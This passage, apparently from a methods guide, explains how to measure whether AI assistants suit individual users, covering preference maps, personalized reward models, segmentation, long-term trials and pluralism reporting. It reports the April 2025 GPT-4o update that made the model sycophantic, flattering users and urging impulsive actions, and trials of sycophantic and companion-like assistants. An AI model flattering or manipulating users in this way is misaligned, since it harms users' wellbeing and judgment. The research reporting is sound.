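Yenket compared several mapping methods and programs on data about milk, paint and fragrances. Different programs placed the products differently even when they used the same method, and when consumers' tastes varied, the conclusions could also differ. Some maps of the more complicated data showed products with the wrong attributes, or had the arrow for average liking pointing away from the best-liked product. Yenket concludes that external maps "may be overused" for complicated data and advises checking them against the original attribute ratings.

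Replacing the panel with untrained users brings another risk, which is that their combined map may represent only some of them. In *Can consumer segmentation in projective mapping contribute to a better understanding*, Ares and Varela (2016) analyzed nine studies in which 81 to 102 consumers had arranged products by similarity. They found two to four groups of consumers in each study, and the arrangements differed greatly between groups. The combined map always looked much like the map of one group, which was not necessarily the largest. An external map built on the combined map could misplace the products for everyone else.

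It makes sense to draw both maps from the same ratings. A dimension of the internal map may recur on new tasks but match none of the panel's attributes. In that case, the tester can ask users how the answers at its two ends differ, and the panel can then define and rate the missing attribute.

### Reward models for individual users

AI researchers use much the same mathematics to train assistants. A reward model is an AI model that scores answers to predict which ones people will prefer, and developers train assistants to earn high scores. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score for everyone. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give each user personal scores by splitting a large table of users and answers into two smaller ones:

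L = W × R

L contains every user's liking for every answer. R scores each answer on a few shared scales, and W shows how much weight each user gives to each scale. The model is called low-rank because it uses only a few scales. In an internal preference map, the points correspond to R and the arrows to W. The main difference is that LoRe calculates an answer's scores from its text, so it can predict liking for an answer that nobody has rated.

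LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so with a single scale running from P to R, every user would have to prefer the same end. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights and splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part, much as centring separates average liking from individual differences. The paper tested both methods on artificial users, many of whom had opposite preferences. With one scale, LoRe predicted 51 percent of choices, about the same as guessing, while the new method predicted 89 percent. LoRe also reached 89 percent with two scales, because the second could run in the opposite direction.

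Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, use ideal points instead. Their system learns a map of answers on which each user's ideal is a blend of a few shared prototypes. The probability that a user prefers answer A to answer B is

h(d_B² − d_A²)

where d is the distance from the user's ideal and h is a rising curve that equals one half when the distances are the same. Sharing prototypes means that a new user needs only a few blending weights, which the system can estimate from a small number of choices.

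### Results on unseen users

The hardest test of these models uses people whose choices were not used in training. The model usually sets each new person's weights from a few of their choices, then predicts others. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe did very well at this on the PRISM dataset of rated conversations. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, later retested the same methods alongside their own, VRF. VRF estimates how uncertain each user's weights are and gives less influence to uncertain cases.

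| Method | Unseen users in PRISM, reported by Bose and colleagues | Unseen users in PRISM, reported by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 61.0% | 60.2% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | Not tested | 61.6% |

LoRe's ten-point advantage over the shared model disappeared when Lee and colleagues tested it with a much smaller underlying AI model. The smaller model may explain the difference, but an error in LoRe's published code is a simpler explanation. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code stored preferred answers as ordinary text and rejected answers as programming lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. When they fixed this, accuracy in their own test fell from about 98 percent to 59 percent, no better than the underlying reward model. They report that the LoRe researchers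 privately confirmed that the error had affected the published figures.

PAL's best result should also be read with caution, because the users' choices in that test followed a rule. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in a later version of *PAL*, predicted 91.6 percent of unseen users' choices between summaries after seeing ten choices from each user. A majority of users always preferred the longer summary, and a minority always preferred the shorter one. The result shows that PAL can find opposite preferences when they are strong and consistent.

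The 2024 version gained almost nothing from extra prototypes when tested on real workers' choices between summaries. Its accuracy for people in the training data was 59.3 percent with one prototype and 59.7 percent with five. Chen, Rege and colleagues suggest that the data contained little variety, because the workers followed strict instructions and the organizers kept those who agreed with them.

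Eldagla and colleagues looked for personal preferences in less restricted data. One dataset, *Community Alignment*, provided choices from 200 people, with a median of 225 per person. Removing every personal weight from the fitted model changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For 60 people whose data had not been used to fit the model, the shared preferences alone predicted 66.6 percent of choices. Adding personal weights based on five of a person's choices lowered this to 65.4 percent, and adding weights based on 50 lowered it to 66.1 percent.

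To check that their method could find differences, they also planted opposite preferences in the PRISM data. With about 15 choices per person, accuracy rose from 54 percent to 83 percent. Preferences that strong would probably have shown up in the original data if the model's representation of the text captured them, but the method could have missed weaker ones. It also matched only about half of the artificial users to their own preferences.

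In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues trained one model to adapt to each person's earlier ratings and another on everyone's pooled ratings. Participants preferred both to an untuned model, but the personalized model's advantage over the pooled one was "surprisingly small".

These results seriously challenge the expectation that ordinary preference data will show large personal differences. They don't settle whether P or Q suits a particular user better, because the models predict choices between individual answers to many different prompts. A small preference that recurs across all of a user's tasks could be hard to detect in one choice and still matter over hundreds. A preference map should still have to pass the same test as the reward models, by predicting new ratings better than the assistants' averages do.

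The scales in a reward model also lack names, like the dimensions of an internal map. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) says the same of earlier models, whose hidden components improved predictions although it was unclear what they represented. Eldagla and colleagues tried to identify such directions with pairs of texts that differed in one quality. When two AI models wrote the pairs for "repetition" from identical instructions, the resulting directions were partly opposed. A trained panel could provide more consistent labels by rating answers from each end of a scale.

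### Real and false segments

The best-known example of segments, or groups of people with similar tastes, comes from spaghetti sauce. In the 1980s the Campbell Soup Company asked the psychophysicist Howard Moskowitz to help improve its Prego brand. According to the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, Moskowitz made 45 varieties that varied in sweetness, spiciness, thickness and other qualities. Trained tasters described them, and members of the public in several cities rated a selection. Moskowitz looked for groups in the ratings rather than the one sauce with the highest average, and found three broad ones, who liked plain, spicy or extra-chunky sauce. No company sold an extra-chunky sauce at the time, and Prego's became a great commercial success.

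The sales show that many people wanted chunky sauce, not that consumers formed three separate groups. Clustering programs will divide almost any set of users into as many groups as the analyst requests. Suppose users' preferences between P and R follow a bell curve with no gap. Splitting them at the midpoint produces two "segments" whose averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the split accounts for 64 percent of the variation. A statistical test on the same ratings would find a large difference between the segments because the program used those ratings to separate them.

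Clustering can also group people by the wrong feature. If the analyst uses raw ratings, a user who gives 9, 8 and 7 may end up far from one who gives 3, 2 and 1, even though both rank the assistants in the same order. Removing each user's mean avoids this. Yenket found that most computer methods formed groups that didn't match people's preferences well. Sorting people by the products they rated highest, or highest and lowest, gave more uniform groups. That comparison favours manual sorting to some extent, because people grouped by a shared favourite are alike by definition. Mapping the most uniform groups separately did little to clarify the more complicated data.

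A better test uses ratings that played no part in forming the segments:

1. Divide each user's tasks at random into two halves.
2. Form segments from the first half only.
3. Compare the segments' liking for each assistant on the second half.
4. Shuffle the assistants' names within each user's tasks and repeat the procedure many times, to see how large a difference chance can produce.
5. Assign new users to the segments from half of their tasks, and check whether the segments predict their ratings on the rest.

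In a hypothetical example, one segment rates P three points above R on the first half of the tasks, and the other rates R three points above P. If the gaps are still about two points on the second half, the segments reflect a lasting difference. If they fall to almost nothing, the program has grouped people by their random errors.

Passing this test doesn't prove that users fall into distinct types, because splitting a smooth range of tastes would also produce lasting differences. The analyst can compare two sets of predictions for the second half, one based on each user's segment and one based on the user's own position on the map. If the individual positions predict better, the segments leave out real differences within each group. Segments may still be useful to a company that can offer only two or three versions of an assistant, but someone choosing an assistant for themselves doesn't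 need to belong to a segment.

Segments that look clear at first can fade. Baverstock, Cho and Zach, in *Identifying consumer preference segments in NPD*, describe a test of five product prototypes by the market research company Ipsos. The whole sample showed no significant preference among the prototypes, but segmentation produced two groups with distinct preferences, much like the users of P and R. In their illustration of a three-day test, consumers' liking ratings varied less by the third day, and the segments were significantly less distinct. Ipsos sells this kind of research, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

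## Following fit over weeks of use

A preference map and the tests behind it record what a user likes over a few days, but the user may then work with the assistant for months. A cheerful opening may please someone on the first day and irritate them by the third week. Another user may find an assistant's caveats tiresome at first and later rely on them. If a user's choice changes within days, the difference is probably noise, but a change after weeks of use may reflect a real change in the person.

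### How liking changes with repetition

Food researchers study how liking changes over time by giving people the same product day after day. Products that people like at first, such as chocolate, soup and juice, often lose some of their appeal, while those they dislike or feel neutral about often gain some. Dalenberg, Nanetti and colleagues (2014) objected in *Dealing with Consumer Differences in Liking during Repeated Exposure to Food* that most of this research averages everyone's ratings of a product. Some people may be tiring of the product while others are warming to it, and an average can hide this. The sensory researcher Egon Köster called the assumption that consumers respond alike "the fallacy of consumer uniformity".

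Dalenberg and colleagues had 45 male students rate drinks from 1 to 7 on six consecutive days. Twenty-two students tried six milk-based nutritional supplements, and 23 tried eight supermarket drinks. The researchers treated each student's ratings of each drink as a separate series, and a clustering program sorted the 316 series into five patterns.

| Pattern | Estimated starting level | Change per day | Pairings |
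|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disliked, stable | 1.5 | No reliable change | 26 |
| Disliked, rising | 2.8 | +0.34 | 36 |
| Slightly disliked, declining | 3.6 | −0.12 | 60 |
| Liked, declining | 5.2 | −0.11 | 90 |
| Strongly liked, stable | 5.9 | No reliable change | 104 |

In the rising pattern, liking grew by about 1.7 points between the first day and the last. Each pattern included at least 21 different students, and the same student could tire of one drink while warming to another, so the patterns don't correspond to types of people. Changes in liking, like fit itself, depend on the combination of person and product.

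The researchers repeated the analysis on 53 people who had rated four snacks on a ten-centimetre line over five days. They again used five patterns. This time three were stable, one rose by 0.25 a day from a low start, and one fell by 0.58 a day from liking into dislike. The average rating of one snack, a wholemeal biscuit with chocolate, had risen from neutral, so people had seemed to like it more over time. The clusters suggested that the increase came from people who had disliked the biscuit at first and came to dislike it less.

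The researchers chose five groups partly by judgment. Their statistical checks suggested four to six groups for the drinks and two to six for the snacks, and they settled on five because with fewer groups they did not see the changes they expected. They also tested the slopes on the same ratings they had used to form the groups, so some of the rises and falls may be due to chance. The data are stronger evidence that averages hide different patterns of change over time than that there are exactly five such patterns.

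### The effects of setting and amount

A short test also differs from ordinary use in its setting and in how much of the product people try. In *The stability of self-reported emotional response and liking of beer in context*, Nijman, Yang and colleagues (2022) had 97 people drink a half-pint of the same lager in a working student bar and in a computer room with dividers between the seats. Participants rated their liking and ten emotions after one sip, half the glass and the full glass.

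Average liking did not differ reliably between the two places or the three amounts. Six of the emotions, including excitement and disgust, were somewhat stronger in the bar. Among the 62 drinkers who repeated both sessions, ratings of liking and emotions had an average reliability of 0.68 after a full glass and 0.60 after one sip. The noise and company of the bar did not make the ratings less repeatable.

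This gives some reassurance about collecting ratings during ordinary use. But Nijman and colleagues tested only one beer, so they could not show whether the setting changes which beer people prefer. The amount a person tries may also matter more for an assistant, because a sip of lager tastes much like the rest of the glass, whereas a user may need a long conversation to discover that an assistant forgets instructions.

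### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update had passed its short tests, but it made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

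OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes three main kinds of evidence the company had about the model's general behaviour before the launch. Offline tests, which run a model on prepared sets of tasks, generally looked good. In A/B tests, a small number of users got the new version and seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. But some expert testers who had spent time with the model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

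The testers had discussed tone and style but had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company gave more weight to users' positive response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra training signal, which it believed had helped weaken the signal that limited sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

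OpenAI published no figures from these tests and withdrew the version before anyone could learn whether users would tire of it, so the episode doesn't show that liking fades. It does show what can happen when a company has plenty of data on how much users like an assistant but only a vague description of how it behaves. A trained panel that rated praise as an attribute could have replaced "slightly off" with a measured difference from the previous version. OpenAI would still have had to decide how much praise was acceptable, because users can like an assistant that isn't safe.

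### Trials that followed people for weeks

Randomized trials give better evidence of how liking changes. The most relevant one is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to make it more or less relationship-seeking. A strongly relationship-seeking version acted like a companion, joking, simulating emotions and claiming personal experience. They assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it from 0 to 100 after each conversation.

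In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the others rose by 0.19. Helpfulness ratings barely differed between the versions and stayed stable. A test on the first day would therefore have exaggerated the appeal of the relationship-seeking versions but given an accurate picture of how helpful people found the assistant.

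Kirk and colleagues also distinguished liking an assistant from wanting it, which they measured by asking how sad people felt when each week's conversations ended. For 23.0 percent of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. That figure alone is weak evidence of a distinct group, because wanting rose for 68 percent of participants and liking fell for 41 percent, so about 28 percent would show both if the two changes were unrelated. Most of the increase in sadness also came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the randomly assigned versions of the assistant, since the relationship-seeking versions raised the odds of this combination by 28 percent.

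An assistant's appeal doesn't always fade with use. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. People felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and neutral versions, and the feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a similar measure fell by 1.7 points a week.

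The two trials used different models, topics and questions, so it is hard to say why they disagree. Agreement may keep its appeal longer than companionship, but neither trial tested this, and steering Llama towards relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic. For Ibrahim and colleagues, first impressions would have predicted later liking fairly well. In a separate experiment, 54.6 percent of 500 people chose the sycophantic version after brief conversations with all three versions. However, an assistant can keep its appeal without benefiting the person using it. After three weeks, people in the sycophantic group were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact than those in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

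Ratings can also rise simply because people get used to an assistant. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who asked an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version of the AI received summaries of earlier conversations, another a profile from a survey, and a third no personal information. Ratings of competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14 points a session, with no reliable difference between the versions. A user who rates an assistant more highly after a week may think it has adapted to them when it has not. Ratings of how appropriate the responses were did not change, so familiarity affects ratings on some questions more than others.

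In the same trial, a first-day test would have exaggerated a weakness of the survey-based version. After the first session, people using that version were 0.39 points less willing to follow the assistant's advice than people using the impersonal one. The gap then shrank by about 0.05 points a session, which would roughly halve it by the fifth day.

Using an assistant can also change what people want from AI in general. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analyzed 981 people who had talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI over a person for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent. It rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned to personal topics and by 9.5 points among those free to choose their topics, but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned to impersonal ones.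 These results don't show whether anyone's preference between two assistants changed, but they suggest that a month of ordinary use between two tests can itself affect the second result.

People's general descriptions of what they want may be more stable. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues also showed returning participants their own descriptions of ideal AI behaviour from two years earlier. Although the share using AI daily had grown from 5.3 to 32.3 percent, 92.0 percent agreed that the description still reflected their preferences. However, people easily agree with their own words, and 46.8 percent edited their descriptions when given the chance. Someone can also keep wanting "clear and honest" answers while changing their mind about which assistant gives them.

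### A blind test before and after ordinary use

None of these five experiments had people compare the same assistants blind before and after weeks of use. A test of fit could do this by combining the experiments' schedules with sensory research methods. In this plan, P and Q are the assistants being considered, and R is a reference that stays the same in every round.

1. Save the reference. R could be an open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download and keep, run with the same settings and system prompt each time.
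2. Run a blind first test, in which the user judges P, Q and R on their own tasks. At the same time, collect all three assistants' responses to some further tasks and store them unseen.
3. Have the user work with P and Q in alternate weeks for at least four weeks, with a coin toss to decide which comes first.
4. Repeat the blind test with some new tasks and the stored ones. For the stored tasks, include both the old responses and fresh ones from the current versions of P and Q.
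5. Run another round after an update, or every few months.

The reference, R, should be good enough to win some comparisons. If it always loses, the comparisons can't show much about a change in the user's preferences. A dated version of a commercial model is less suitable because the provider may withdraw it.

Dalenberg and colleagues recommend testing foods for at least four days, but assistants probably need longer tests. At the average rates of change that Kirk and colleagues found, the 11-point advantage in engagingness would still have been more than nine points after the first five sessions.

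Alternating the assistants gives the user similar experience of both. If the user worked only with P, P's ratings might rise through familiarity alone. Letting the user pick an assistant could also bias the ratings. In two experiments by Shi and colleagues, people rated a conversation with an AI more favourably if they had asked for an AI than if they had asked for a human. An AI judge found no difference in how empathetic the AI's responses were, so getting what they asked for probably affected people's ratings.

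Experience with one assistant can affect how people rate the next. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), in which the same people tried different versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot, warns of this and suggests looking at how ratings change during each week as well as how high they are. Weekly ratings are more informative if they cover different kinds of task separately. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), for example, asked people each week how useful AI was in eight situations.

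### Telling a changed person from a changed assistant

Suppose a user's first-round ratings on the nine-point scale average 7 for P and 6 for R. The provider then updates P, and the updated version averages 5 in the second round. This illustrative table shows three explanations for the two-point drop.

| What happened | R in round 2 | Stored responses from old P in round 2 | Current P in round 2 |
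|---|---|---|---|
| The user has become stricter with every assistant | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| The user has tired of P's manner | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| The update made P worse for this user | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Two subtractions separate these explanations:

effect of the update = current P in round 2 − old P in round 2

change in liking for P's manner = (old P in round 2 − old P in round 1) − (R in round 2 − R in round 1)

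In the last row, the update accounts for the full drop, since 5 − 7 = −2, and the user's liking for P's manner has not changed. In the middle row, the update has no effect, and the change in liking is (5 − 7) − (6 − 6) = −2. Real results will usually mix the three causes. The tester can tell from the reference alone that a user has become stricter, but needs the old responses to tell a bad update from a user who has tired of P.

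The stored responses should be ones the user has not seen and so can't remember. The tester can divide the tasks between the rounds at random, so that neither set is easier on average. Stored answers can go out of date, so questions about news or prices are a poor choice.

The tester can't rely on the provider to announce a change. OpenAI did not proactively announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. A tester can send the same few prompts to P and Q every week, collect several responses to each and store them with their dates. The trained panel can rate old and new responses in mixed order without knowing which is which. If P's score for praise rises from 3 to 9 while R's stays the same, P has changed, even if the user hasn't noticed.

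A change in the user also has to be larger than their normal inconsistency. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues had 404 people choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, and people changed their answers about 6 to 20 percent of the time, more often when the choice was difficult. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session. The models differed more the further apart the sessions were, which constant random error would not explain.

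A test of assistants can use the same reasoning by comparing repeat judgments made a few days apart with those made several weeks apart. For example, a user might make the same choice on 17 of 20 pairs after three days but on only 12 of another 20 after six weeks. A difference this large could easily be chance, so the user would need to judge more pairs to find out whether their taste had changed.

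Even a well-designed test leaves several causes tangled together:

- After weeks with P, the user may recognize its style, which makes the second test less blind than the first. The user's guesses about which assistant is which show how serious the problem is.
- The user may have learned to write prompts that suit P. Comparing results on the stored prompts with results on new ones can reveal this, though the user's work may also have changed.
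- If an update makes P much worse, R may seem better beside it, so R's ratings can change even though R has not. Judging R and the old responses from P in a separate session reduces this effect.
- A test with memory switched off leaves out any benefit from an assistant that remembers the user's earlier work.

We also can't tell from one person what would have happened without the weeks of use, since their taste might have changed anyway because of a new job or something they read about AI. Researchers can find this out for a group by assigning some people to do something else. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. A similar trial could give everyone the blind test twice and have only half of them use P and Q in between. Any difference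 in how the two groups' preferences changed would then be an effect of using the assistants.

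## Reporting results for people who differ

A test of one person can end with a recommendation for that person, but a developer, employer or public body that tests hundreds of people has to report results from users who disagree. An average doesn't show whom each assistant serves badly, though it is the easiest result to report. This gap matters for pluralistic alignment, a term researchers use for several different goals. A fit score is more informative about some of those goals than others.

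### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms. Suppose people ask an assistant whether their city should cap rents:

- Overton pluralism means presenting the full range of reasonable answers, such as the case for a cap, the case against it and the positions in between. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.
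- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a given perspective. If a user asks for a tenants' union's view, the assistant gives that view and not a caricature of it.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. If half the city's residents want a cap, the assistant favours one about half the time.

Sorensen and colleagues point out problems with all three. A badly drawn Overton window creates false balance, and steering towards a broad group can produce stereotypes. A model that matches a population repeats its common opinions even when they are harmful, and somebody first has to choose the population.

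A fit score comes closest to measuring steerable pluralism, though researchers disagree about whether suiting an individual counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalization as a kind of steering, towards one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat it as a related but separate field, because predicting what one user prefers doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in a population.

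Without an instruction, an assistant shows only its default manner, so testers have to compare answers with and without one to measure steering. Wu and Bodhwani add that the change must bring the assistant closer to the target, since an assistant can change a lot and still miss it. In a constructed example, a user's ideal score for detail is 5, and assistant P's answers score 11. After the user asks for less detail, they score 6, which cuts the distance from the ideal from 6 points to 1, so the steering worked. If the score had dropped to 0, P would have changed more but ended up 5 points from the ideal.

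Liking is a poor measure of Overton pluralism, because people tend to prefer answers that take their side. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 contested issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval among people on the conservative side of an issue was 0.74 for answers that argued their side and 0.68 for balanced answers. On the liberal side, the figures were 0.75 and 0.69. A fit test made up of political questions would therefore slightly favour a one-sided assistant.

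How much one person likes an assistant is also no evidence of distributional pluralism, which concerns how often a whole population gives each answer. But fit scores from many people suit another proposal by Sorensen and colleagues, the jury-pluralistic benchmark, which explicitly models different people's ratings.

### Testing the range of views

Liking scores can't show whether an assistant covers the range of people's views, so coverage needs its own test. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built one with 1,208 people chosen to resemble the US population. Each person wrote their view on three of 60 questions, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well eight models' answers represented their perspective. A clustering program grouped people by their votes. A model counted as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating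 was at least 4 out of 5.

The models covered between 35 and 41 percent of viewpoints on average. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the figure to only 69 percent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't show how well current assistants perform, but the method still applies.

The score depends on whether larger groups count for more. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer might cover only two of them, one held by about 61 percent of participants and the other by about 5 percent. It would score 2/6, or 0.33, if all viewpoints counted equally, and about 0.66 if each counted in proportion to its supporters. A report should give both scores, because the first shows how many viewpoints are missing and the second shows how many people hold them.

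Coverage alone rewards an assistant for listing as many views as possible. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair it with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people actually hold. AI models cannot yet safely replace people in this work. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a set of arguments.

An assistant may also cover fewer views once it has the user's opinion. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, compared AI answers with the range of views in natural online discussions and found that models covered less of that range when the user revealed a belief. A tester can check for this by asking each question twice, once with the user's opinion and once without. This matters most for assistants with memory, which may already have the opinion stored.

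### What a report should contain

Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for claims about pluralism. Researchers should state which form of pluralism they are testing, whose judgments define success, how they collected those judgments and the AI responses, and which measure tests the claim. They should also report the size of each group and the uncertainty of its results. A report on fit needs further items, listed in the constructed template below.

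In this invented study, 200 UK adults each rated P, Q and R blind on 24 of their own tasks. The analyst used half of each person's tasks to form segments and the other half to calculate the liking figures. A trained panel described the answers, and subject experts checked a separate set of answers for errors.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel scores for detail, hedging and warmth (0 to 15) | 11, 9, 5 | 4, 3, 5 | 8, 5, 12 |
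| Mean liking (1 to 9) | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Users whose average rating was 7 or more | 40% | 25% | 26% |
| Users whose average rating was below 4 | 7% | 3% | 6% |
| Mean liking in segment A (90 users) | 8.0 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Mean liking in segment B (80 users) | 4.9 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Mean liking in segment C (30 users) | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Worst-served segment | B | A | C |
| Answers with a factual error, out of 300 (limit 5%) | 6 (pass) | 8 (pass) | 31 (fail) |

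The sample did not include people under 18, people who mainly use AI in a language other than English, or people who are not online. Only nine participants were over 65.

P has the highest mean, so a leaderboard would put it first. But segment B rates P only 4.9, whereas no segment rates Q below 5.4. An employer who can offer only one assistant has to decide whether the average or the worst-served segment matters more. If users can choose between P and Q, the mean rises to 7.3, because segment A gets P and the others get Q. Segment C still averages only 5.6, so none of these assistants suits it well, which the overall mean doesn't show. The developer's next step is to find out what the 30 people in that segment want.

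Each participant also gets a personal result. Here are two from the same constructed study:

| | Preferred assistant | Lead over the other (P or Q) | Reliability | Same choice on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 12 | Q | 2.4 points | 0.91 | 17 of 20 |
| User 41 | P | 0.5 points | 0.55 | 11 of 20 |

The reliability figures use the earlier formula. Users' true preferences between P and Q have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the standard errors are 0.7 for user 12 and 2.0 for user 41. User 12 has good reason to choose Q. For user 41, the report should say that the test found no clear preference.

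The worst-served group needs careful reporting because the lowest of many averages is partly due to chance. Suppose ten groups of 20 users all have a true mean of 6.5, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. Each group's average then has a standard error of about 0.34, and the lowest of the ten will typically be about 6.0. An analyst could wrongly conclude that this group is badly served. To avoid this, the analyst can identify the worst-served group from half the participants and report that group's average liking from the other half. Very small groups also risk privacy, since colleagues may recognize the three people in a segment of an office study.

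Reporting only the overall result is risky too, because errors about different groups can cancel. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, in which 80 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second choose option A. A model that predicts 20 percent for the first group and 80 percent for the second is badly wrong about both, but its overall figure of 50 percent is correct.

### Groups by age, country and politics

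Some leaderboards already report results by group, but they define the groups in advance instead of deriving them from what people like. The research company Prolific runs one called HUMAINE. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Prolific recruited 23,404 people from 22 groups in the US and UK, defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and compared them on four qualities and overall. The analysts weighted the results to match the census.

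Age made the most difference to the rankings. Across 28 models, rank within an age group differed from overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it ranked second and tenth. Each group made a broadly similar number of comparisons, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why age stands out. But many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, and a tiny difference in preference can move such a model several places.

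Those models are now out of date. Prolific's *Product Updates* reports that age was still the largest source of disagreement when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the ranking. It also reports that the top models did about equally well across groups, while other models' results varied considerably.

In September 2025, Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, launched SEAL Showdown, which occasionally shows people two answers during their ordinary chats and asks which they prefer. The launch post, *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025), calls the rankings "representative", but the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) says that the median user was 31, 88.6 percent had a college degree and only 7.4 percent were 55 or older. About 60 percent had voted three times or fewer, which is too few for a personal ranking.

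Gu reports that ChatGPT led among users aged 30 to 50, that it tied with Claude among younger users, and that Gemini tied with both among users over 50. Gemini also tied for first in Africa and Oceania. Showdown's ranking method could explain these ties. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that clearly beat it, and one model clearly beats another only if their margins of error don't overlap. Small groups have wide margins, so more models tie for first. Africa and Oceania had the smallest shares of users, at 8.6 and 2.1 percent, and there were also few older users. The ties alone therefore don't show that Gemini is more popular with these groups, though it may be.

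Even a large sample leaves few votes per comparison when analysts divide it by group and model pair. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used a later HUMAINE dataset of 174,000 votes and kept 15 models. The smallest ethnic group it lists had 1,392 votes. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so this group averaged about 13 votes per pair.

A clear difference between groups may still be a poor guide to what individual members prefer. Suppose 60 percent of younger people prefer P to Q, and 60 percent of older people prefer Q. Separate leaderboards would correctly rank P first for younger people and Q first for older people, but anyone who followed them would have a 40 percent chance of getting the wrong assistant.

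Political labels have the same weakness. Stray and colleagues found that many participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others, and that views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main political divide. They therefore grouped people by their position on each issue. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite research in which short descriptions of people's values predicted their ratings better than demographics did.

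Segments based on what people like should predict liking better than demographic groups do, provided the segments hold up on new tasks. But nobody knows a person's segment until that person has rated some answers, and no census records how many people belong to each. Demographic groups, such as those based on age or ethnicity, are known in advance, and comparing them can show that an assistant fails people whom society already serves badly. A report can use both by showing who is in each segment. If people over 55 make up 15 percent of the constructed sample but 40 percent of segment C, the developer has found an age gap that doesn't show in the averages. When testing the segments on new tasks, the analyst can also check how well age alone predicts the ratings.

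### Personal or pooled preferences

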